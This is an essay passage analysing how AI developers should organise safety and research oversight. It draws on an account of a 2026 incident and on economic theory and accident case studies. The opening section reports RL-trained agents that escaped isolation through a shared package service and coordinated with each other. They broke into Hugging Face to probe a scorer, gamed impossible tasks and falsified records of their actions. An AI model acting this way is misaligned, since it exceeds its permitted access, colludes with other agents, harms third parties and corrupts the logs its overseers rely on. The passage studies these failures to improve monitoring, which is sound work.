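Developers also make a research choice when they decide how to isolate their training and test environments, because isolation makes some experiments slower or impossible. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 involved both this choice and the design of rewards.

In May and June, OpenAI began RL runs for several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the training tasks were supposed to give agents no internet access and no contact with one another, but their environments shared a service that supplied software packages. Agents that needed files they couldn't reach began using this service to leave requests for other agents, and some found a way through it to the internet. Training continued in the meantime, so the model learned in an environment where these methods worked.

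The attack on Hugging Face happened during tests with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden string as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

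Impossible tasks were again important. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. METR found that most of the agents looking for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake.

OpenAI called the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident. METR thought the attack was aimed more at finding out how the automated scorer worked. Agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but they reasoned that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never built that check, so the attack gained them nothing. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents also falsified parts of the record of what they did, on a small scale. A monitor therefore can't always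 trust the record of a model's actions, which is one more reason to keep the model's reasoning readable.

METR did not examine the earlier training. The claim that rewards strengthened these habits rests on OpenAI's own analysis, which used monitors the company had improved with hindsight. The claim is plausible and unflattering to OpenAI, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

Like other capability tests, these ran without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its customers' models. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the software and instructions from its products. A research team that removes safeguards to measure a capability therefore needs stronger barriers around the test than an ordinary user would.

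OpenAI learned this late, and its research was delayed as a result. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that some training had stopped for two weeks and that the largest planned RL runs were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI later wrote that raising the security of its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Hugging Face, which had taken no part in the tests, had to deal with a break-in.

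### Whether closer integration would have prevented it

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the technical report as saying that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response were still unaware of the board |
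| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The service failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Security staff closed known routes and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A new alert showed unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

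Closer contact between research and safety staff could have helped at two points. Someone trained to look for reward hacking might have noticed the broken tasks, or the rise in probing, while the models were still in training. If the May observation had reached the people handling the July outage, they might have understood that they were dealing with cooperating agents as well as a faulty service.

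In June, the responders had found the message board, and the advice was still to let the run continue. Eight days later, their own leaders didn't know about the board. These events count against the simple explanation that one department knew and another didn't. Better communication within the response team would have helped more than a common manager for safety and research. It would also have helped if somebody had known what cooperation between supposedly isolated agents could lead to.

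If the second-hand account of The Information's report is right, OpenAI's safety and research teams both already reported to Chen while these warnings accumulated, and this shared management didn't prevent the attack. This is weak evidence against integration, because sharing an executive doesn't ensure that specialists read each other's logs. The July reorganisation isn't evidence for or against integration, because Wired reported it just one day before the intrusion began.

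A separate safety function would not necessarily have solved the problem either. An independent reviewer with the power to refuse the restart on 7 July would have needed to know about the message board and understand what it meant. With only the July evidence, that reviewer might well have approved the same repairs.

OpenAI's own remedies concern monitoring and authority, and it could have made these changes under either reporting line. Its earlier monitoring concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on frontier RL runs, and did not cover every workload that used tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The company is extending it towards all such workloads. Severe alerts now go to security and research staff at any hour, and if the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they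 are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also plans to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it is assessing its own system, and an incident is easier to catch after one has studied it.

### Doing safety research away from the frontier

Another argument for integration is that safety research depends on frontier development. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argued that the company had to study frontier systems because some serious dangers may appear only in very capable models and some safety methods work only with large ones. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Sam Altman called the division between safety and capabilities a false dichotomy and said that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models.

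Much safety research doesn't need frontier models. Mathematicians can define the conditions under which a flawed reward misleads training without running a model. The Pythia comparison used small open models that anyone can download, and it still showed that training could erase a signal useful for monitoring. Developers can help by publishing their methods. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets from OpenAI's monitorability tests, along with code for calculating g-mean², so outside researchers can apply them to other models.

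Other questions do require frontier models or information about them. Nobody can determine from a small model whether the exposed reasoning harmed GPT-5.4, because the answer depends partly on how much RL GPT-5.4 received, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood Research thought that even the tiny share of this RL that was affected might exceed the amount used in almost all published research on the problem. A weak model is also a poor choice for testing safeguards against a model that tries to evade them, because it is too easy to defend against. Researchers can often use small models to discover how a fault arises, but to find out how much it matters in the strongest current model, they need access to that model or to detailed records of its training.

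Anthropic's argument therefore holds for part of the field, but it supports less than developers sometimes want it to. As with capability tests, a researcher can have access to a frontier model without working for the company that built it. Redwood's reviewers and METR's investigators, for example, were not on OpenAI's staff. Researchers can also study the strongest existing model without anyone building a stronger one.

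Safety progress is also hard to distinguish from general progress. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues gave each of a large set of language models a single capability score summarising its results on standard tests, then measured how strongly scores on safety benchmarks correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A developer can report safety progress on such a benchmark simply by releasing a more capable model. On some other benchmarks, including a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous.

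A benchmark can be useful despite a high correlation, since people want truthful models whatever the cause. But the correlation weakens the claim that a particular improvement came from safety research. The models in that study are now old, and its correlations may not hold for current ones. The distinction it drew is still useful, as later work on monitorability shows. The larger Pythia model predicted text better but was harder to monitor, so progress in capability would not have fixed the problem by itself.

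Critics of AI developers argue that safety staff who work there end up speeding up the development of capabilities. Their usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers shape its training. Researchers concerned with alignment helped to develop this method, which then helped companies turn language models into chatbots they could sell. A developer can also pay for safety work that improves the product and neglect the rest, while its safety team reassures customers and regulators. Critics add that staff lose influence or leave if they object too often.

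Moving the research elsewhere only partly answers this objection, because developers can use published findings too. But an outside institute chooses its own projects and can publish results that a company would prefer to keep quiet. The overlap also varies with the work. Training a model not to cheat makes it both safer and more useful to paying customers, so research leaders have good reason to fund it. Monitoring mostly adds expense, as Constantin's estimate of a 20% computing overhead suggests. If one research executive controls both budgets, monitoring is more likely than this training to be cut when computing power is short.

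### Training for researchers and early review

Premise 2 is right that a release review comes too late for many of these choices. A developer can address this by teaching research staff how the known failures arise. Staff who design RL tasks should know what a model learns from impossible tasks, and those who configure graders should know why a grader must not see the model's reasoning. Staff who design new architectures should measure monitorability as well as performance.

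People who understand safety can still miss accidents, as the exposed reasoning shows. A review before each large training run could cover the tasks, what the graders can access, the monitoring plan and how the environment is isolated. Automated checks could then look for departures from that plan, as OpenAI's scanner now does for exposed reasoning. The reviewers need to read configurations and logs and get quick answers from researchers, but the two groups don't need to share a boss.

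Supporters of integration can fairly reply that researchers make many small choices every day, and a document written before the run won't show a reviewer all of them. A safety specialist who sits with the training team may notice when somebody changes a grader. That is a good reason to place specialists inside research teams, but a manager outside research can still set their pay and decide whether to promote them.

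## The trade-off between informed and unbiased decisions

A safety specialist who sits with the training team but reports to a manager elsewhere still has to get her findings to whoever makes the decision. Economists have studied the general form of this problem since the early 1980s: one person knows the facts, another has the authority to decide, and the two want somewhat different things. Their theory is useful here because it measures the loss from a biased decision and the loss from an uninformed one on the same scale.

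### What a biased expert reports

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who has to act on it. The sender loses nothing by talking and can't prove what he says, a situation economists call cheap talk.

Suppose a research leader knows how much freedom a new AI model can safely have, on a scale from 0 (a sealed test environment) to 1 (release to everyone, with every tool). A safety officer wants to grant exactly that much, but the leader accepts more risk and would grant a little more. If she believed whatever number he gave her, he would give one slightly higher than the true one. She knows this, so she would discount his number, and he would exaggerate further to compensate. His precise numbers would soon be meaningless.

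Crawford and Sobel showed that some information can still get through, but only in a coarse form. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing how they talk or listen, the sender divides the scale into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. The closer the two parties' preferences, the more the reports convey. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.)

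In the standard example, the safe amount of freedom is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the officer's loss is the square of the gap between the freedom she grants and the safe amount. The leader's bias, *b*, is how much more than the safe amount he would grant. If *b* is 0.1, he can credibly say only "low" or "high", with the boundary at 0.3. The officer grants 0.15, the middle of the lower interval, when he says "low", and 0.65 when he says "high". If the safe amount is exactly 0.3, he would like 0.4, halfway between her two responses, so he doesn't mind which one he gets. He prefers 0.15 when the safe amount is below 0.3 and 0.65 when it is above, so he has no reason to lie. But the officer then grants 0.65 both to an AI model that can safely have 0.35 and to one that can safely have 0.95.

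The largest possible number of intervals, *N*, is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. With a bias of 0.1, *N* is 2. With a bias of 0.25 or more, *N* is 1, so the report gives the officer no information and she grants 0.5 to every AI model. She may do the same even when the bias is small, because an equilibrium in which she ignores the leader always exists. Her expected loss is then 0.083, compared with 0.031 when she listens to a leader whose bias is 0.1.

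### Delegating, listening or looking

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, asked whether the person with authority would do better to hand the decision over. He found that she would, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. In the standard example, the expected losses are:

- if the research leader decides: *b*²
- if the officer decides on his report: 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3
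- if the officer examines the evidence herself: *v*, the variance of her error

In the formula for reporting, the first term is what the loss would be if all *N* intervals had the same width. The second is the extra loss that results from the leader's bias making the widths unequal. The table assumes that an officer who examines the evidence has an error variance of 0.02, so she is typically wrong by about 0.14 in either direction.

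| Who decides, and on what | Loss when *b* = 0.1 | Loss when *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Research leader, on his own knowledge | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Safety officer, on the leader's report | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Safety officer, on her own examination | 0.020 | 0.020 |

If we compare only the first two rows, integration does better when the bias is small and separation does better when it is large. At a bias of 0.3, the report contains no information, but the officer still does slightly better than the leader, even though the officer knows nothing about the particular AI model and the leader knows everything about it.

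The result holds beyond the two biases in the table. Whenever the leader's reports convey anything, *N* is at least 2, so the second term of the formula alone is at least *b*² and the leader should decide. Pinghan Liang states Dessein's result in the same way. Even when the reports convey nothing, the leader remains the better choice until his bias reaches about 0.29. A safety officer who depends entirely on the research leader's reports should therefore hold the decision only when those reports convey nothing.

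If the officer examines the evidence herself, she does worse than a leader with a bias of 0.1 but much better than both alternatives when his bias is 0.3. She does better than the leader whenever her typical error is smaller than his bias. She could reduce that error with better tools, help from researchers or access like that of an embedded assessor. Poor elicitation would make her examination less useful. If it made her overestimate the safe amount by 0.1 on average, her loss would rise by 0.1², or 0.01, but would still be far below 0.083.

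The numbers are only illustrative. Applying the rule to a real developer would require estimates of the leader's bias and the officer's error.

Whether the officer should defer also depends on how uncertain she is. If an AI model is a routine update and the safe amount must lie within a range half as wide, her loss from deciding with only that knowledge falls from 0.083 to 0.021. She should then overrule any leader whose bias exceeds about 0.14. When an AI model is very unfamiliar, she has more reason to defer to the people who built it, even though a mistake may then be most serious.

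### Intermediaries, vetoes and limits

Developers can also choose arrangements between these extremes. Dessein found that an intermediary is sometimes the best person to decide. Suppose the leader's bias is 0.3 and an executive with a bias of 0.15 decides based on the leader's report. The leader tells this executive more than he would tell the officer, because they disagree less, and the expected loss falls to 0.066. This may be the best theoretical defence of OpenAI's July reorganisation, since Glaese had led alignment before she took charge of both research and safety. It works only if the executive's preferences lie between those of the two sides. Liang found that the ranking of delegation and reporting can reverse when an intermediary controls what information reaches the top.

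Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the person with authority worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. But Marino (2007) argued in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* that the veto does better in a reasonable alternative set-up.

Many safety decisions are yes or no. *Accept or Reject* shows that for such decisions, an informative recommendation leads to the same outcome as delegation when the decision maker has no information of her own. Suppose the net benefit of releasing an AI model is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and only the leader knows it. The officer wants to release the model if the benefit is above 0, and the leader if it is above −0.2. When the leader recommends release, the average benefit is 0.4, so the officer always agrees. She never uses her veto, and a fifth of the AI models she would have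 wanted to stop are released. A head of safety with a veto over training runs, as OpenAI's September guidelines propose, needs her own evidence for the veto to make a difference.

A fixed limit can work better than a veto. Suppose the officer lets the leader grant any freedom up to 1 − *b*, where *b* is his bias. The expected loss is then *b*² − 4*b*³/3, or 0.054 when *b* is 0.3, which is lower than under either full delegation or reporting. The officer needs to know roughly how biased the leader is, but nothing about the particular AI model. She also has to check that he respects the limit, and keep to it even when he has a good argument for an exception.

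### Evidence that the officer can check

Some communication between research and safety staff is more credible than cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, and notes experimental evidence that people dislike lying. Logs and test configurations are closer to verifiable disclosure. If the officer knows a test took place and the leader won't show her the result, she can assume it was bad, which gives him a reason to show it. But she has to know the evidence exists. At OpenAI, the people handling the July outage could not have asked for the May observations of the message board, because they didn't know about them. A researcher's opinion that a low score looks wrong is also hard to verify.

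The leader may not have the knowledge in the first place. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, Pei (2015) studied a biased sender who must spend resources to learn. The sender reports everything she finds out, but she studies the question in less detail. The officer then gets a vague report, and access to the research team's files wouldn't help her because nobody looked closely. By contrast, a preliminary paper by Argenziano, Squintani and Severinov (2011), *A Numerical Analysis of Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, modelled a biased sender who may invest so much in information that the final decision is more precise than in the ideal case. Whether research staff investigate too little or too much probably depends on how they expect the answer to affect their plans.

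*Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) found that sharing some control can make reports more candid when two activities are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. When they are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse. Strong safeguards and wide release look like complements, so a research leader who controls safeguard engineering might report more openly to the officer who controls release. Training and safety testing that compete for the same computers look more like substitutes.

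### One person with two tasks

So far the leader's bias has been a given. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how pay and promotion can create such a bias. Their main example is a teacher who is supposed to teach both basic skills and higher-level thinking, when tests measure only basic skills. A bonus for test scores makes the teacher work harder on basic skills and neglect higher-level thinking. A research leader is in a similar position if the company can easily see benchmark scores and launch dates but can't tell how hard he looked for dangers.

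When performance on the measured task is perfectly visible and the other task is invisible, their formula for the best bonus reduces to

bonus = *B*₁ − *kB*₂

where *B*₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, *B*₂ is the value of a little more effort on the other, and *k* is how much effort leaves the second task for each unit added to the first. Let *B*₁ be 1 and *k* be 0.5. If effort on safety is worth as much as effort on capability, the best bonus is 0.5. If safety effort is worth twice as much, the bonus should be zero. If it is worth three times as much, the company should penalise measured progress, even though it wants that progress.

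Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a fixed wage is best when people can move effort freely between the tasks and the work is worthless if the unmeasured task gets no attention. Under those conditions, any bonus for the measured task leads people to put all their effort into it. With a fixed wage, people who don't mind working up to a point will divide their time as the company asks. Removing a launch bonus can therefore do more for safety than adding a safety bonus, particularly if the safety bonus rewards something easy to count, such as completed documents. OpenAI's proposal to judge research leaders partly on their safety cases carries this risk unless somebody also judges their quality.

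Another remedy is to divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a company should assign easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else, and give the first person stronger incentives. It should also make only one person responsible for each task. This supports having a separate safety assessor whose salary doesn't depend on launches.

The result applies here only if the tasks can be separated, which is plausible for assessing an AI model but less so for designing the rewards that train it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that the way a company divides jobs doesn't affect what its managers know, which leaves out the main argument for integration. The evidence they cite, such as electronics firms' preference for in-house sales staff when individual sales are hard to measure, comes from businesses very different from AI research.

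### Opposed advocates

It can be useful for a separate safety team to look only for problems, though critics sometimes complain about this. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, give a reason why. They compare one neutral investigator with two who each argue for one side, in a setting where investigators' pay can depend on the decision but not directly on how hard they searched.

Suppose a developer has a default plan for releasing an AI model. It would restrict the release if there were evidence of danger and relax the safeguards if there were evidence of safety. If both kinds turn up, or neither does, it keeps the default. Each search takes the investigator 1 unit of effort and succeeds 30% of the time.

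A neutral investigator is hard to motivate. A reward for keeping the default would pay him even if he did nothing, so the developer has to reward him when the decision changes. But if two searches both succeed, they cancel out and the default stands. To get him to commit to both searches, the developer has to pay 3.5 units on average, although the work costs him only 2. If he can do the searches one at a time, no reward of this kind works, because once the first succeeds, the second can only lose him the reward.

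Hiring two advocates avoids this problem. The developer pays one advocate when it restricts the release and the other when it relaxes the safeguards. Each wins 21% of the time (30% × 70%), so a reward of about 4.8 units covers the effort. The total expected pay is 2 units, and both advocates search. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension, finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially under advocacy.

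This argument for separation differs from the one about bias because neither advocate has to be neutral. It requires a decision maker above them who can weigh the evidence, and both advocates need good access to that evidence. If the safety advocate can't read the training logs, she is less likely to find a real danger, while her opponent can search as well as before. Having both advocates report to a research executive also undermines the arrangement if that executive rewards only one kind of success.

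### What the theory leaves out

Squared-error loss penalises too much caution and too much risk equally. Suppose granting too much freedom is penalised four times as heavily as granting too little. A leader with a bias of 0.1 always errs towards too much, so his expected loss rises from 0.010 to 0.040. An officer who examines the evidence can deliberately grant less freedom than her best estimate suggests. If her errors follow a normal distribution, her expected loss is about 0.037, and she now does slightly better than the leader. If the factor is ten, his loss is 0.100 and hers is 0.053.

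Catastrophe may instead begin at a threshold. If disaster follows whenever an AI model gets 0.25 more freedom than is safe, a leader with a bias of 0.1 never causes a disaster, while a leader with a bias of 0.3 always does. An officer with a typical error of 0.14 causes one about 4% of the time, or less than 1% if she allows 0.1 less freedom than she estimates is safe. (These figures ignore the ends of the scale.) Severe losses therefore don't automatically favour the independent officer, because she also needs to know enough to avoid large mistakes.

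The comparison is too favorable to the leader because it assumes that he knows the truth. People in one company often share beliefs, including wrong ones. If everyone there overestimates the safe amount by 0.1, a leader with a bias of 0.1 is wrong by 0.2 and his loss is 0.040. The officer's loss is 0.030 if she shares the belief and 0.020 if she doesn't. Moving her to another department won't help if people in both departments share the belief.

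Bias also changes with commercial pressure. A leader whose bias is usually 0.1 may have a bias of 0.3 when a competitor is about to launch. If this happens in more than one decision in eight, his average loss exceeds the officer's 0.020. A company that lets him decide in quiet periods may find it hard to take that power away under pressure, because its other executives want the launch too.

Safety staff have biases too. They may lean towards caution because people will blame them for an accident but not for a product that never appeared. Or they may lean towards approval to keep their colleagues' goodwill, much as auditors in a field experiment in India reported differently depending on who chose and paid them. A bias of 0.3 in either direction would raise the officer's loss to 0.110, more than an equally biased leader's. An officer known for excessive caution will also hear less from researchers,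 because their preferences are further apart.

Finally, the examples leave out the effect of delay. At a bias of 0.3, the officer's examination gives a result 0.063 better than deciding on the leader's report, so it is worth doing only if the delay does less harm than that. Chen's point about faster release cycles is relevant here. An AI model stays unreleased while people review its release, but a faulty training run continues while they review a decision to stop it. A researcher who wants to stop his own run is also arguing against his own interest, so there is little reason to make him wait for a second opinion.

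## What other hazardous industries show

The safety officer in those models may know about a danger but lack the authority to stop the work, or she may have the authority but not know about the danger. People often confuse these two failures. An officer who lacks authority needs a veto, her own budget or a manager outside the project. An officer who lacks information needs data, technical staff and contact with the people who build the system, and moving her further from them could make things worse. Many accidents involve both failures, so supporters of integration and separation can cite the same disaster.

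### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas leaked through. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the boosters, and a contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them.

The engineers who best understood the danger of the Challenger launch worked for Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's boosters. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, recounts that they had been discussing problems with the booster joints for years. The night before the launch, they warned Marshall that cold weather could freeze the O-rings and cause a disaster. Thiokol's executives and Marshall's project managers rejected calls for a delay. The engineers had the detailed knowledge of the booster that supporters of integration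 would want, but their managers could overrule them.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, found that nobody had thought to invite a NASA safety representative to that night's teleconference. At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development. At headquarters, NASA's chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety and a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality assurance, and another spent a tenth.

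The safety staff had also failed to assemble and analyse their own records. Engineers found damage or gas leakage at this type of joint on only one of the first nine shuttle flights but on more than half of the next sixteen. Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance told the commission that his staff had the data and that the trend "jumps off the page at you" once someone puts the data together.

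Senior managers who could have stopped the launch were uninformed too. In 1985 the head of NASA's shuttle flights heard that testing the joints at a higher pressure would reduce O-ring damage. The Rogers Commission thought the higher pressure was probably causing the damage, by blowing holes in the putty that protected the O-rings. Much of the paperwork also wrongly listed the joint as having a working backup seal. Marshall had placed a formal launch constraint on six flights because of O-ring damage, without telling anyone outside Marshall. The commission concluded that NASA's management structure had let safety problems bypass key shuttle managers.

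Some of this ignorance came from a decision by a safety official. In 1983 the director of safety, reliability and quality assurance at the Johnson Space Center in Houston proposed relaxing the rules on reporting problems. The programme's managers agreed, so Marshall no longer had to report most flight safety problems to the programme's managers. The director later said he had been trying to streamline the system.

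The Challenger disaster is evidence for separation, because the engineers' own managers overruled them and the safety office reported to the people it was supposed to check. But an independent office that hadn't analysed the O-ring data could have contributed little to the pre-launch teleconference.

### Columbia

The commission recommended a safety office that reported directly to NASA's administrator, with authority across the agency. Seventeen years later, on 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) described what had become of the recommendation.

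NASA had created a separate safety office, but its head never received direct authority over safety work across the agency. Much of the money for that work still came from the programmes. This left a conflict of interest, because the shuttle programme in effect bought safety services from NASA's centres and so paid the experts who were supposed to oversee it. Outside reviewers criticised the lack of independence in 1990, 1999 and 2002. One manager in Houston represented his centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and NASA expected him to assess his own activities independently.

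The board also found that the safety staff were too weak technically to carry out detailed analyses of their own, so in committee "the other side almost always has more information and analytic capability". They could approve the engineers' work without checking it, or argue against people who knew more than they did. The board traced part of the problem to a 1996 contract that moved much of the safety work to a private company, after which NASA lost many of its own experts. It also found that system safety engineering was separate from mainstream engineering and too weak to influence the shuttle's design. This last finding supports integration, although people usually cite Columbia as an argument for independence.

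Both failures occurred during the flight. After launch videos showed the foam strike, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers in the shuttle programme refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the images that could have shown it. Their colleagues estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for. The company that did the analysis had recently moved this work from an experienced team in California to a less experienced one in Houston, and nobody asked the California team for help. The results were presented to engineers for 40 minutes, but to senior managers for only three.

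The engineers who wanted images had no power to get them. The safety staff at the meetings were mostly silent, and a veto alone might not have changed that, because they would have had to understand how unreliable the Crater result was to use it.

The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority as well as a stronger safety office. Its engineers would set the shuttle's technical standards, analyse its hazards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund them directly, and they would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. Only they would be able to grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a standard. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 hazards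 in its most serious categories, and more than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

The investigation of the Columbia space shuttle accident supports combining independence with hands-on technical work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed a technical authority that would be independent of the shuttle programme, but whose staff would do their own engineering instead of reviewing other people's conclusions. The Board expected people inside NASA to resist its changes.

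### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a single sensor, although the aircraft carried two.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify new American airliners as safe, delegates much of the work to the manufacturers' employees. Its reason, that the people who design a complicated aircraft know most about it, resembles premise 1 of the argument for integration. Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 "authorized representatives" who checked its work on the FAA's behalf. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure,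 presents the results of an 18-month investigation into how this arrangement worked.

The FAA delegated more work to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it assigned Boeing 28 of 87 certification tasks, but by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had at first kept MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated those as well. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. There were more than 60 representatives for each engineer.

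The representatives knew things that the FAA needed to know:

| When | What representatives knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| From 2012 | A Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic | The committee found no evidence that any of the four who knew told the FAA |
| 2013 | Boeing planned to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, because doing so could mean more certification work and pilot training | One agreed to the plan, and the committee found no evidence that he or she told the FAA |
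| 2016 | MCAS might activate repeatedly or respond to faulty sensor data | One raised this inside Boeing, which did not deal with it properly, but did not tell the FAA |
| 2017–2018 | Boeing was delivering aircraft on which an alert about disagreeing sensors did not work | One who knew took no action to inform the FAA |

Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds, so the simulator result was important. The person who raised concerns in 2016 had identified problems that contributed to both crashes, but could not get Boeing to fix them. The FAA had the authority to refuse certification but knew too little about MCAS to do so. The international panel thought FAA specialists would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details.

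In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey doesn't establish that pressure changed any particular decision on the MAX. The rules also didn't require representatives to report everything they knew, so some of their silence was allowed. The Senate Commerce Committee heard from an employee with a clearer conflict of interest, who had to prepare General Electric engines for tests and also run those tests for the FAA.

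The FAA had made itself less informed through a reform it introduced in 2005. Under the older system, individual representatives dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The reform let Boeing appoint and manage the representatives, and put company managers and advisers between them and FAA specialists. This saved the FAA time but made worried representatives less likely to talk to someone outside Boeing.

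Specialists inside the FAA lacked power too. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes how FAA managers overruled them on rudder cables for Boeing's MAX and on lightning protection for its 787. In a draft survey from 2020, 49% of the FAA safety employees who responded believed safety concerns would not be addressed. A regulator with a formal veto can therefore fail in the same way as a company's safety team if the regulator's leaders side with the company.

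The Boeing case also supports a mixture of inside and independent reviewers. The representatives had access to the engineers and their data but depended on Boeing for their careers, while the FAA was independent but had too few people to understand what it was approving. The FAA needed more engineers of its own and representatives who could report a problem without risking their jobs. More formal authority would have helped little, since the FAA could already refuse to certify the aircraft.

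### Who pays the checker

A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat could show how the same checkers behaved under different rules, which accident reports can't. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year experiment, which covered environmental audits at 473 industrial plants. Under the usual rules, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants for a new arrangement. At these plants, they assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other staff repeated some of the measurements to check them, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate reports.

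Under the usual rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, while repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and plants cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so hiring better people doesn't explain the difference.

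This is the strongest evidence here for separation, and it complicates the idea that independence reduces knowledge. The auditors could enter the plants and take readings under either arrangement. The regulator was uninformed because the auditors had a financial reason not to report what they found, or not to look very hard. The regulator learned more once the plants no longer chose their auditors.

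The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. A developer that moved its safety team's salaries outside the research budget but had nobody repeat the tests would be copying only part of the arrangement.

The evidence from banks is about employees, so it applies more closely to an AI developer's internal safety team. Banks have risk managers who set limits on what traders and lenders may do. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) measured the strength of risk management at 72 large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Its index included whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

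Companies that scored higher on the index before the 2008 crisis had lower tail risk during it, meaning their shares lost less on their worst days. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

Because the index scores date from before the crisis, the losses can't have caused the differences between them. But a cautious chief executive may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the bank might have done well even with a weaker risk officer. The index also combines status, independence and experience, so we can't tell from a high score which of them helped. The study supports giving safety staff high rank and strong influence inside the company. It is less useful for deciding who should manage them, and it did not directly measure how well risk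 managers understood what the traders were doing.

### Naval reactors

The best case for integration comes from the United States Navy. Naval Reactors, a joint organisation of the Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for the reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers, from research and design to operation and disposal. By 2003 it had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board studied it as a model for NASA.

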